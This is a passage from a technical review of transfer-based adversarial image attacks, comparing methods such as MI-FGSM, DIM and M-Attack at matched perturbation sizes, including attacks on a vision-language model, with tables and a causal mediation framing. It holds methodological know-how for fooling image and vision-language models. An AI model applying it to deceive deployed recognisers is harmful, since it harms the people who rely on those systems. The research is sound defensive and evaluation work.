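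M-Attack improved greatly as its perturbations grew, but AttackVLM did not improve even when the ℓ2 size of its perturbations nearly quadrupled. This fits the first-order rule that size multiplies alignment, since a larger perturbation helps little if the alignment is close to zero. However, ε and the ℓ2 size increase together in this experiment, so it doesn't measure the effect of size at a fixed ε.

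Most of M-Attack's ℓ2 size could come from movements that contribute almost nothing to the attack, with a much smaller consistent part responsible for its success. At each step, M-Attack crops the picture at random before computing the gradient. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients of successive crops were almost perpendicular, so each step is about equally likely to raise or lower a given pixel value. If a value takes 300 random steps of size 1 and can't move beyond ±16, it ends up almost equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The resulting RMSE would be about 9.5, close to M-Attack's 9.2.

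M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops, which makes successive steps point in more similar directions. Its perturbations have a 22% larger RMSE than M-Attack's, and Zhao and colleagues say it makes fuller use of the ℓ∞ budget. Its success rate on GPT-6 Astra was also 20 percentage points higher. Some of that gain may come from the larger perturbation, but steadier gradients should also improve the perturbation's direction, and the published results don't include a version of M-Attack enlarged to the same RMSE.

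## Attacks that transfer better at the same or a smaller ℓ2 size

If one attack transfers better than another with an equal or smaller perturbation, a larger ℓ2 size can't be the reason. There are several such comparisons on image classifiers, including an October 2026 table of seven attacks.

### Seven attacks at one budget

Dai and colleagues ran the seven attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate at ε = 16. They did not publish RMSE, but they did publish the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality that can be converted:

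RMSE = 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20).

The RMSE values below are converted from the published average PSNR. They are approximate because averaging PSNR over images is not quite the same as averaging RMSE. The last two columns show the same attacks with a penalty that Dai and colleagues propose.

| Attack | RMSE | Success | RMSE with penalty | Success with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.5 | 32.0% | 7.5 | 32.3% |
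| MI-FGSM | 11.5 | 42.9% | 8.6 | 44.2% |
| MDCSMI | 13.4 | 46.7% | 12.4 | 46.9% |
| DIM | 11.5 | 57.1% | 9.0 | 57.2% |
| GRA | 11.9 | 74.7% | 10.4 | 75.2% |
| MDCSMEF | 10.0 | 81.2% | 9.5 | 83.0% |
| OPS | 12.5 | 96.1% | 11.4 | 95.7% |

MI-FGSM and DIM produce perturbations with almost exactly the same RMSE, and therefore almost the same ℓ2 size, but DIM's success rate is 14 percentage points higher. DIM randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient, and the gap comes from this difference in method rather than from ℓ2 size.

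MDCSMI and MDCSMEF both give each pixel value its own step size, which can only shrink as the attack proceeds. MDCSMI applies this rule to momentum, and MDCSMEF applies it to gradients averaged over sampled points near the current image. MDCSMEF's RMSE is a quarter smaller than MDCSMI's, yet its success rate is 34 points higher. MDCSMEF also needs more gradient computations at each step because of the averaging.

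These success rates include the surrogate, which makes up an eighth of the average and can therefore account for at most 12.5 points of any gap between attacks. Most attacks fool their surrogate nearly every time. If both MI-FGSM and DIM did so here, their transfer success rates would be about 35% and 51%, a slightly larger gap than in the table.

Across the seven attacks without the penalty, the rank correlation between RMSE and success is about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few attacks. It also depends heavily on the two MDCS attacks. Without them, the other five have exactly the same order on both measures, but this is probably a coincidence. MI-FGSM, DIM and GRA have RMSEs between 11.5 and 11.9, a difference far too small to explain success rates that range from 43% to 75%.

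PGD's RMSE of 9.5 is well above the 7 that Chen and colleagues call typical. Dai and colleagues gave PGD a step size of 2 instead of the 1.6 they used for the other attacks, which probably explains part of the difference.

### A penalty that makes the perturbation smaller

With the penalty, the attack maximises

loss − λ · ‖δ‖∞

within the usual budget, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This looks pointless at first, because the perturbation's largest value usually still reaches ε. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty instead reduces the number of saturated pixel values, which would lower the ℓ2 size while leaving the ℓ∞ norm unchanged.

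The attack keeps a second list of numbers, v, with one entry for each pixel value. Each step is

new δ = clip(δ + α · u − α · v),

where u is the direction from the original attack. After each step, the attack adds to v according to how far each pixel value now is from its original. If the absolute entries of v then sum to more than λ, the attack moves all of them towards zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero, until the sum equals λ. For example, with entries of 5, 4, 1 and 0.5 and λ = 3, it subtracts 3 and leaves 2, 1, 0 and 0. Only the two pixel values that have been furthest from their originals are then pulled back at the next step.

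For MI-FGSM, the penalty reduced the RMSE from 11.5 to 8.6, while the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Under the first-order rule, alignment must improve by about 34% to keep RMSE × alignment constant after this reduction. The original perturbation was therefore not the best one for its size, because making the best one smaller would have reduced its effect.

The other six attacks showed the same pattern, with RMSE reductions between 5% and 22%. Their success rates changed by less than 2 points, and most changed by less than half a point. With 1,000 pictures, changes this small are safer to read as no loss of success than as a gain.

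Dai and colleagues tuned λ separately for each attack on the same 1,000 pictures they used to report results. This favours the penalised versions, although the success rate of MI-FGSM was fairly stable over a wide range of λ. For PGD, MDCSMEF and OPS, the penalty improved LPIPS, a measure of visible change based on a neural network, by an average of 12% with the ResNet-50 surrogate and 7% with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, for which they did not fully retune the settings.

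The penalty may not account for all of the reduction in perturbation size. The original attacks normally apply a sign function at the end of each step, but the published update with the penalty does not. Dai and colleagues also tried penalties on the ℓ2 norm and on the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). These gave RMSEs of about 9.8 and 9.4 and success rates of 44.6% and 42.4%, so both made MI-FGSM's perturbations smaller with little effect on success. Much of the reduction may come from what the three versions share, including the absence of the sign function. Testing a version with no sign function and λ = 0 would show whether it does.

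### Gradient steps as long as sign steps

Researchers had already tested what happens without the sign function. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign step in 2021 with a step along the gradient of equal ℓ2 length:

step = α · √N · g / ‖g‖₂.

This is called the fast gradient non-sign method. It is consistent with the earlier result that a sign step raises the surrogate's loss most under an ℓ∞ budget, because that result applies to a single step that uses the whole budget. An iterative attack takes many small steps, and the budget does not yet restrict the early ones. In those steps, following the gradient raises the loss most for a given ℓ2 length.

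Cheng and colleagues give the example of a two-value gradient, (0.5, 0.1). The sign step (1, 1) points 34 degrees away from it, while a gradient step of equal length, about (1.39, 0.28), points exactly along it. If clipping limits each value to 1, the gradient step becomes (1, 0.28), which is still within about 4 degrees of the gradient but 27% shorter than the sign step. Matching the lengths before clipping therefore does not guarantee that the final perturbations are the same size.

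Cheng and colleagues reported perturbation sizes without units. The values fit best as final ℓ2 sizes on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the momentum attacks' perturbations would exceed the largest possible size at ε = 16, and on a scale from 0 to 255, all the perturbations would be smaller than a single step. The table uses this interpretation to estimate RMSE. The cosine is between the perturbation and the surrogate's gradient. All values are averages over four surrogates, and the transfer success rate covers four ordinary victim models for each surrogate.

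| Attack | Step | Estimated RMSE | Cosine | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | sign | 5.1 | 0.61 | 27.7% |
| I-FGSM | gradient, equal length | 4.6 | 0.98 | 37.5% |
| I-FGSM | gradient, adaptive length | 8.9 | 0.91 | 46.5% |
| MI-FGSM | sign | 11.5 | 0.64 | 56.6% |
| MI-FGSM | gradient, equal length | 8.8 | 0.82 | 55.4% |
| MI-FGSM | gradient, adaptive length | 12.4 | 0.59 | 60.0% |

Without momentum, the equal-length gradient step raised transfer by nearly 10 points, although the final perturbations were about 10% smaller. With momentum, it made the perturbations 24% smaller, and transfer fell by about a point. The paper's text lists the size reductions as 2.1% and 11.2%, but these are the absolute differences between the published sizes.

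The first-order rule fits both results reasonably well. Without momentum, RMSE times cosine rises from about 3.1 to 4.5, and transfer improves. With momentum, clipping shrinks the perturbation enough to offset its better direction, so the product only falls from about 7.4 to 7.2. This is only a rough check, because the cosine is measured against the surrogate's gradient, not the victim's.

Momentum gave a different result against three adversarially trained victims. With equal-length gradient steps, the average transfer success rate rose from 21.8% to 25.2%, despite the 24% reduction in ℓ2 size. Perhaps the changes that clipping and the gradient step removed did little to fool these models.

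The adaptive version lets the length vary. It ranks the gradient values by magnitude and scales the gradient so that the pixel value at a chosen rank moves by α, while those with larger gradients move further. Without momentum, this nearly doubled the RMSE relative to the equal-length version and raised transfer by 9 points, even though the cosine fell slightly. However, the paper gives the rank as 12,000 for the size measurements and 120,000 for the success rates. If neither number is a misprint, the perturbations used to measure success were smaller than the sizes in the table.

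### Momentum at equal size

In the table above, MI-FGSM with equal-length gradient steps transfers 9 points better than I-FGSM with adaptive steps, even though their RMSEs are nearly the same. This complicates the conclusion from Chen and colleagues' fourth test, in which perturbation size seemed to explain almost all of momentum's advantage.

The October 2026 results show the same thing without the uncertainty over units and ranks. PGD succeeds about 32% of the time both without the penalty, at an RMSE of 9.5, and with it, at 7.5. MI-FGSM with the penalty succeeds 44.2% of the time at an RMSE of 8.6, which is between those two. So momentum seems to improve the perturbation's direction as well as increase its size, at least when the attack uses no other technique. Chen and colleagues added momentum to an attack that already resized pictures at random and smoothed its gradients. Those techniques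 may have already provided much of the improvement in direction, so that momentum mainly added size.

### Tuned gradient steps

Yuan and colleagues also replaced the sign step with a gradient step in their Adaptive Perturbation attack. They multiplied the gradient by a constant tuned on separate validation images, without matching the step's length to anything. They reported RMSE directly, under the name RMSD. The table shows their results at ε = 16 with an Inception-ResNet-v2 surrogate, averaging transfer over eight ordinary victim models.

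| Attack | Original RMSE | Transfer | RMSE with gradient step | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | 11.1 | 79.4% | 9.7 | 81.8% |
| VT | 10.8 | 83.5% | 10.3 | 87.0% |
| EMI | 11.3 | 91.2% | 10.2 | 93.4% |
| AI-FGTM | 11.3 | 76.5% | 9.7 | 79.6% |

All four attacks made smaller changes and transferred better. For TIM, which blurs the gradient, the success rate rose from 86.5% to 88.6% on Inception-v3 and from 56.4% to 68.2% on an adversarially trained version of the same model.

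On ImageNet, however, the original attacks kept the settings from their own papers, while the gradient steps used a newly tuned scale. Step size affects both RMSE and transfer, so tuning the original attacks might have narrowed the gap of 2 to 4 points.

The CIFAR-10 experiments are fairer because Yuan and colleagues also tuned the original attacks. At ε = 8, replacing the sign step in MI-FGSM lowered the RMSE only from 5.84 to 5.75, while average transfer to seven ordinary victim models rose from 85.8% to 89.6%. Since the ℓ2 sizes nearly match, this result supports a modest benefit from the method itself.

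Yuan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is less convincing than the measurements. They start from an earlier finding that perturbations transfer better when the pixels interact less, meaning that changing two pixels together does little more than the two changes do separately. They then approximate the average interaction of a momentum attack as

Aγ² + 2Bγ³,

where γ is the scale of the gradient step and B is not negative. They treat the sign step as a gradient step with a very large γ, so their smaller γ gives less interaction and should improve transfer. But the same argument would favour an arbitrarily small step, which would leave the picture almost unchanged and fool nothing. It also ignores the difference in direction between a sign step and a gradient step, which was the reason for making the change.

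### Softer versions of the sign

Zou and colleagues replaced the sign function with tanh, which keeps some of the sign function's evenness in how much each pixel changes. In their main test against six defended models, tanh alone cut the mean absolute change by about an eighth, while the average success rate stayed about the same, at 82.4% compared with 82.0%.

The same test contains a more direct example of a method effect. After Zou and colleagues replaced the sign and momentum, they narrowed the blur that the attack applies to its gradients. The mean absolute change barely moved, from 7.86 to 7.82, but success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. RMSE can differ even when the mean absolute change is equal, although a large difference seems unlikely here.

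Their full attack also increases the step size over time. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, the published PSNRs convert to an RMSE of 9.4 for this attack and 11.6 for the original. Its average success rate against the six defended models was 45.2%, compared with 41.3% for the original.

Han and colleagues rescaled the logarithm of each gradient value, so that small gradients still move their pixels, but by less than large ones. A gradient of (0.8, 0.00000001) becomes (1.46, 0.54) instead of the (1, 1) that the sign function gives. Adding only this rescaling to I-FGSM raised average transfer to ordinary victims from 23.8% to 32.5%. The paper does not report perturbation sizes, and the rescaled step in this example is 10% longer than the sign step, so the gain can't be taken as evidence of better transfer at equal ℓ2 size.

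Another experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that longer steps do not help against every victim model. They raised the step scale from 2 to 5 in a momentum attack with several input transformations. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, success on the ordinary model Inception-v4 rose from 86.2% to 87.2%, but success on one adversarially trained model fell from 67.5% to 54.7%. The longer steps probably pushed more pixel values to the ℓ∞ limit and made the perturbations larger. If so, the larger perturbations had a worse direction for attacking the adversarially trained model.

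### Why size can still matter

A smaller perturbation that transfers better shows that the method matters, but it does not show that size has no effect. Let A be MI-FGSM and B the version with Dai and colleagues' penalty. Then

B(8.6) − A(11.5) = [B(8.6) − A(8.6)] − [A(11.5) − A(8.6)].

The left side is the observed gain of 1.3 points. The first bracket is the method effect at an RMSE of 8.6, and the second is the size effect on MI-FGSM. If size has no effect in this range, the method effect is also 1.3 points. But in Chen and colleagues' fourth test, one attack gained about 2.5 points per unit of RMSE. If MI-FGSM gained at the same rate here, the size effect would be about 7 points and the method effect between 8 and 9. The published results fit both possibilities equally well because they don't include A(8.6).

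The comparison between MI-FGSM and DIM doesn't have this problem, since their sizes already match. The method effect is 14 points at an RMSE of 11.5, but the comparison doesn't measure how much either attack would gain or lose at another size.

Size also seems to matter within a single method. When Dai and colleagues made the penalty too strong, the perturbations became very small and the success rate collapsed. When Cheng and colleagues switched I-FGSM from equal-length to adaptive gradient steps, both size and transfer rose. Both results fit the first-order rule, but each change affected more than size.

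The rule also suggests that attacks with better directions should gain more from each extra unit of RMSE. One could test this by enlarging the penalised MI-FGSM perturbations from 8.6 back to 11.5 while keeping ε at 16. If success rose well above 44.2%, the penalised attack would have a better direction and could also gain from a larger size. Dai and colleagues' comparisons across values of ε can't replace this test, because they change the ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ2 size together.

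## What else changes when ℓ2 size changes

An experimenter can increase the ℓ2 size of an attack's perturbations at a fixed ε by taking more steps, taking longer steps, or pushing the unsaturated pixel values further. Each option also changes something else, and that other change may explain any improvement in transfer. Comparisons between methods have the same problem. For example, the attacks in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) differ both in total perturbation size and in how finely the perturbation varies across the image.

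### Performance on the surrogate

More attack steps usually raise the surrogate's loss along with the perturbation's ℓ2 size. An experiment that varies ℓ2 size by changing the number of steps will overstate the effect of size if the higher loss itself helps transfer, and understate it if the extra steps overfit to the surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of loss functions suggested that surrogate loss matters little once an attack has thoroughly fooled the surrogate, but it can matter in short attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted a momentum attack to perturbations that vary gradually across the image. When they attacked an adversarially trained model using its own gradients, the restriction raised untargeted success after one step but not after ten.

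Step counts are also hard to compare without step sizes. The PGD attack on classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* takes ten steps of a quarter of the budget, so a pixel value can travel 2.5 times the budget in total. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 steps of size 1 at a budget of 8, which allows 12.5 times the budget. The best control is to record surrogate loss and RMSE after every step for several step sizes, then compare perturbations with the same loss but different RMSE.

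### Saturated pixels

Two perturbations can have the same RMSE of 11.3 even if one changes half the pixel values by 16 and the other changes all of them by 11.3. For a gradient with normally distributed values, the first perturbation raises the loss about 13% more than the second if it changes the most influential half, and about 29% less if it changes a random half. (These are first-order estimates, with every change in the right direction.)

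Attacks have little freedom in how they spread their changes when the RMSE is close to ε, so tests there, such as Chen and colleagues' at an RMSE of 15, favour the size explanation. Testing at several smaller sizes avoids this problem, and reporting the share of saturated values shows whether two attacks spread their changes similarly.

Where the changes fall in the picture also matters. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, altered photographs so that face-recognition models would no longer match them to the person. Raising the limit on the face and lowering it elsewhere, with the average limit per pixel still at 16, increased success from 60.1% to 92.9%. But the limit on the face rose to as much as 32, and the ℓ2 size probably grew too, because ℓ2 gives large changes more weight. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from location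 alone.

### Smoothness and frequency

Any perturbation can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually over many pixels, and high-frequency waves change sharply between neighbouring pixels. With the usual scaling, the squared ℓ2 size equals the sum of the squared wave strengths, so two perturbations with the same ℓ2 size can have different mixes of frequencies.

Many transfer methods also change the perturbation's frequency content, on purpose or as a side effect. *TESSER* (2025), for instance, combines a new way of weighting gradients with a penalty that reduces high-frequency content. A gain from smoothness can then be mistaken for a gain from size, or vice versa.

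In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added wave patterns of different frequencies to ImageNet pictures, one at a time, each with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 on the 0 to 1 scale. If that norm applies to each colour channel, the RMSE is about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

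The victim model's training also mattered. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary model with models trained on noisy images or adversarial examples. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. With high-frequency noise of the same ℓ2 size, it did much worse than both. So perturbations of the same ℓ2 size can do different amounts of harm, even when they aren't computed from any model's gradient.

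Experiments with adversarial perturbations are less well controlled, and the following comparisons did not match ℓ2 size. Using a budget of 16, Sharma and colleagues restricted perturbations to a fixed number of frequency components, which were the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen ones. The lowest worked best, so the benefit did not come simply from searching a smaller space. The low-frequency attack transferred better than the unrestricted attack to defended models, but not between undefended ones. On small CIFAR-10 images, restricting the attack to low frequencies only reduced its success.

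In *SmoothFool*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019) computed smooth perturbations and scaled each so that its largest change was 16. The success rate when transferring from VGG16 to ResNet-101 was 12.6% without smoothing and 20.7% with a wide Gaussian blur.

This scaling probably also increased the ℓ2 size. Among 150,528 independent, normally distributed values, the largest is typically about 4.6 times the root mean square, so scaling the largest to 16 gives an RMSE of about 3.5. The same blur leaves a 224 by 224 picture with far fewer independent regions, so the largest value is only about 3.6 times the root mean square and the RMSE is about 4.5, nearly 30% higher. Real gradients are more uneven than this, so the actual difference could be larger.

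Two newer experiments also give conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD attacks on vision-language models at ε = 8 succeeded 79.0% of the time with low frequencies and 82.3% with high ones. With 400 samples, that gap could easily be due to chance. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that restricting an attack to smoother perturbations lowered average success from 60.1% to 41.3%, but milder smoothing raised MI-FGSM's success against one recogniser, FaceNet, from 47.0% to 70.7%. *Frame the adversary* (2026) still treats the choice of frequencies as an open question. A transfer experiment that varies the frequency of adversarial perturbations at equal ℓ2 size is still missing.

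Dabouei and colleagues' normalised measure of roughness would help with such an experiment:

roughness = ‖δ − blurred δ‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂².

Smoothness can be measured separately from size with a ratio that stays the same when a perturbation is doubled. On VGG16, this ratio was about 0.87 for ordinary minimal perturbations and 0.05 for smooth ones. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also proposes comparing a perturbation with a smoothed copy, and notes that the field has no established measure of smoothness.

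*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* measures local invariance as the share of small shifts after which a perturbation still fools the surrogate. Attacks with higher local invariance tend to transfer better, but part of this correlation may come from ℓ2 size, which the measure doesn't control for. A larger perturbation can lose more of its effect when shifted and still fool the surrogate.

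### Clipping to the valid pixel range

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 shrinks a perturbation and can also make it less smooth. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 250 and 240 and the attack adds 12 to each. Clipping reduces the first change to 5 and leaves the second at 12, which creates a sharp step in a previously smooth perturbation. Clipping affects larger perturbations more often, so they lose more of their intended size and gain more of these steps. An analysis that uses the intended sizes therefore understates how much transfer improves per unit of actual RMSE.

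The basic control is to measure ℓ2 size and roughness on the finished image. Dabouei and colleagues also propose a smoother form of clipping. It finds the values outside the valid range, blurs a map of their positions, and uses the blurred map to reduce the changes there and nearby, repeating until every value is valid. This preserves smoothness but also shrinks neighbouring changes that were already valid, so it reduces the ℓ2 size more than ordinary clipping.

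### Input resolution

Most deployed classifiers resize or crop a picture before classifying it. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, so side-by-side changes of +16 and −16 can cancel while two changes of +16 survive. Both pairs have the same ℓ2 size before the picture is shrunk. Tests that leave out the victim's preprocessing therefore tend to overstate how well rapidly varying perturbations work. Li and colleagues found that including the preprocessing lowered I-FGSM's average success rate from 13.8% to 12.2%.

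The effect is much larger when an attack depends on the positions at which a model samples the picture. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved those positions by half an output pixel, MI-FGSM lost between 44.5 and 55.5 percentage points on three recognisers and 11.0 on the fourth, while a smoother attack lost at most 3.5. Some of the apparent transfer between models can therefore come from a shared resizing grid. Testing on victim models with different input sizes and their own preprocessing reveals this, and measuring RMSE again after resizing shows how much of the perturbation reaches the model.

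Resizing can also distort the measured perturbation. When Parlayıcı and colleagues recovered perturbations by subtracting resized originals from the adversarial images, the largest change was 16 with the interpolation method the attack code had used and 53 with another. The perturbation therefore has to be measured against the exact image the attack started from.

### General image damage

*Shared Vulnerabilities* warns that untargeted success at ε = 16 may overstate how much models share adversarial directions, because some of it may come from damage that makes a picture hard for any model to classify. A study of ℓ2 size would then attribute too much of the size effect to shared weaknesses.

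The paper's three main controls on its classifiers are reducing ε to 4, requiring the attack to produce a specific wrong label, and using only pictures that all the compared systems classify correctly. The table shows average transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary classifiers on 500 pictures. All the attacks except PGD include techniques meant to improve transfer.

| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 16 | Untargeted, ε = 4 | Targeted, ε = 16 | Targeted on the surrogate itself, ε = 16 |
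|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

With both a target label and ε = 4, OPS succeeded 0.3% of the time and the others never did.

At ε = 4, every attack still fooled the surrogate at least 94% of the time, so failed optimisation doesn't explain the fall in untargeted transfer. The targeted results are harder to interpret because AWT and BFA rarely reached the target label even on the surrogate. We can therefore infer little about damage from their failure to transfer.

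These controls make damage less likely, but they also remove some genuine transfer. A smaller ε weakens the effect of a good adversarial direction as well as the distortion. Two models may also share a direction that lowers the true label's score but predict different wrong labels.

PGD's result also suggests that damage explains only part of the success at ε = 16. With the same ε and fairly long steps, its examples fooled the other models only 6.2% of the time. Damage could explain OPS's 71.9% only if OPS distorted pictures much more harmfully than PGD, perhaps through a larger ℓ2 size or different frequencies. The paper reports no RMSE, so this can't be ruled out. A more direct control would be to add each perturbation to a different picture. Its size and frequencies would stay the same, apart from clipping, but it would no longer be tailored to the picture. Any remaining success would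 come from damage or from directions that work on many pictures.

OPS's advantage over PGD also depends on the models. It was large on ordinary models, but among four adversarially trained classifiers at ε = 4, OPS transferred 5.9% of the time and PGD 5.8%.

### Unequal tuning and computation

New attacks often get more computation or more careful settings than the baselines, which makes the new method's effect look larger than it is. Li and colleagues built the TA-Bench benchmark to reduce this problem. It covers more than 30 attacks and uses 5,000 images that all ten of its main victim models classify correctly.

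Three of the attacks, IR, VT and TAIG, average gradients over several altered copies of the image. VT computes 20 gradients at each step. When Li and colleagues used the same kinds of alteration and the same number of gradient computations with simple baselines, the baselines did better than the published methods. Averaging may therefore explain more of the published methods' success than the ideas their papers emphasise. It also steadies the signs of the gradient, which can enlarge the perturbation, so computation and ℓ2 size may change together.

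Li and colleagues tuned the settings of other methods on 500 separate pictures. They then tested each method with plain I-FGSM and with a stronger procedure that combines momentum with random noise, resizing, shifting and dropped patches. The table shows success rates over ten surrogates at ε = 8, calculated from their average victim accuracies.

| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the stronger procedure |
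|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 57.6% |
| FIA | 19.9% | 45.9% |
| ILA++ | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| NAA | 27.4% | 57.4% |

NAA improved I-FGSM by 19 points but did not improve the stronger procedure, and FIA made the stronger procedure worse. A method's gain over a weak baseline may therefore be one that ordinary techniques already provide. But TA-Bench does not match ℓ2 sizes under its ℓ∞ budget, so these results don't show how much of each gain comes from ℓ2 size.

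An attack can also look strong because its victims are weak. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the victim was an adversarially trained model from 2020. Using robust surrogates raised success against robust victims by an average of 6.49 points. An attack can therefore succeed more often because its surrogate suits the victim, rather than because of its method or ℓ2 size.

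### Statistics that hide or create differences

Success rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for differences to appear. Parlayıcı and colleagues show this with MI-FGSM at six budgets. They compared success rates when a recogniser received the whole photograph and when it received an aligned crop of the face. They also measured how much the crop changed the similarity score between the altered and original photographs.

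| ε | Success on the whole photograph | Points lost with the crop | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | 0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 | 0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | 0.028 |

The loss in success varies by a factor of 8.2, while the change in similarity varies by a factor of only 1.34. Similarly, a size effect can seem to disappear when nearly every picture already fools the victim. Reporting the victim's average margin alongside the success rate would show when this happens.

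Sharma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test has the opposite problem. Attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded about 14.4% of the time at nearly every frequency setting, but the victim already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images. The attacks added so few errors that the test could hardly show whether frequency mattered.

Two attacks with the same average ℓ2 size can perturb individual pictures by very different amounts. Suppose attack A gives every picture an RMSE of 8, while attack B gives half of them 4 and the other half 12. A succeeds on every picture if an RMSE of 6 is enough to change the label and on none if it takes 10, while B succeeds on half of them in both cases. Attacks that stop at the first success can produce such uneven sizes, because they leave easy pictures with small perturbations. Matching the sizes picture by picture removes the problem.

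Dropping pictures that the surrogate misclassifies changes the sample. Chen and colleagues did this separately for each surrogate. At the accuracies that Dabouei and colleagues report, 1,000 random pictures would shrink to about 715 for VGG16 and 774 for Inception-v3. The remaining pictures tend to be easier to classify, which probably lowers transfer success. Attacks from the same surrogate are still tested on the same pictures, but comparisons between surrogates mix the effect of the model with the effect of the sample. Using only pictures that every model classifies correctly fixes this, although it favours easy pictures even more.

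Djilani and colleagues instead count a success whenever the victim model's prediction changes, even if the original prediction was wrong. An attack can then succeed by correcting a mistake, so their success rates are not directly comparable with rates measured against the true label.

Because competing attacks usually run on the same pictures, a paired test is the right way to compare them. Parlayıcı and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the pictures on which the two results differ. Suppose A fools a victim on 200 of 500 pictures and B on 180, with 50 pictures on which only A succeeds and 30 on which only B does. A test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.2, while McNemar's test gives about 0.03. They run the test separately for each victim because an average over several victims can hide a victim that shows no effect.

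## How to compare attacks at a fixed ℓ2 size

Changing the attack method can affect transfer by changing the ℓ2 size of the perturbations. It can also affect transfer by choosing different signs, spreading the changes differently over the image or producing a smoother pattern. In causal inference, ℓ2 size is called a mediator because the method affects it and it affects transfer. A matched-ℓ2 comparison tries to remove the part of the method's effect that comes through size and measure the rest.

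### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the two routes with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the aspirin. To isolate the drug's own effect, one compares treated and untreated patients who all take the same dose of aspirin.

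The attack method corresponds to the drug, and RMSE corresponds to the dose of aspirin. As before, A(s) and B(s) are the success rates of attacks A and B at RMSE s. Suppose A normally gives every picture an RMSE of 7 and B gives every picture an RMSE of 12.

| Effect of switching from A to B | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | B(12) − A(7) | Which attack succeeds more often when each runs as usual? |
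| Controlled direct effect | B(s) − A(s) | Which method is better if both have an RMSE of s? |
| Natural direct effect | B(7) − A(7) | How much better is B if it keeps A's usual size? |
| Indirect effect | A(12) − A(7) | How much would A gain from B's usual size? |

The controlled direct effect is the method effect, and the indirect effect is the size effect measured on A. When sizes vary between pictures, the natural direct effect differs from the controlled one because it keeps each picture at the RMSE that A would have given it. Pearl points out that there is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the RMSE blocks the route through size, but no variable can be fixed to block the direct route.

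Natural effects are easier to measure in attack experiments than in medicine, where the experimenter would have to observe the same patients with and without the treatment. One can run both attacks on the same picture, record both RMSEs, and then give A's perturbation the size of B's. The remaining difficulty is to change the size without changing anything else.

### A decomposition with invented numbers

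Suppose an experiment gave these success rates:

| Attack | RMSE 7 | RMSE 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 44% |
| B | 41% | 57% |

The total effect is 57 − 32, or 25 points. If we first enlarge A's perturbations and then switch to B, size accounts for 12 points and method for 13. If we switch to B first and then enlarge the perturbations, method accounts for 9 points and size for 16. The two splits differ because B gains 4 points more than A from the extra size. The first-order rule predicts this kind of difference, since size multiplies alignment.

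Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse switch. Here the reverse switch goes from B to A at B's usual size and has an effect of 44 − 57 = −13, so the total effect is 12 − (−13) = 25. Adding the indirect effect of 12 and the natural direct effect of 9 gives only 21, because it leaves out the 4 points that appear only when both the attack and the size change.

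Papers can use the term "natural indirect effect" for different calculations. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, defines it with the new treatment in place, which gives 16 points here, while Pearl's definition gives 12. Publishing all four success rates is the clearest solution. Averaging the two orders would give 14 points for size and 11 for method, but that is only a convention.

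### Why adjusting for measured size can mislead

There are two problems with the much easier approach of running the attacks as usual, measuring the RMSE of every perturbation, and including it in a regression of success on method.

The first is that the adjusted result no longer estimates the total effect, and can be larger or smaller than it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes. The total effect was an increase of 2 percentage points, and adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points. The penalty that Dai and colleagues added to MI-FGSM could produce the same pattern, because it made the perturbations smaller without reducing success.

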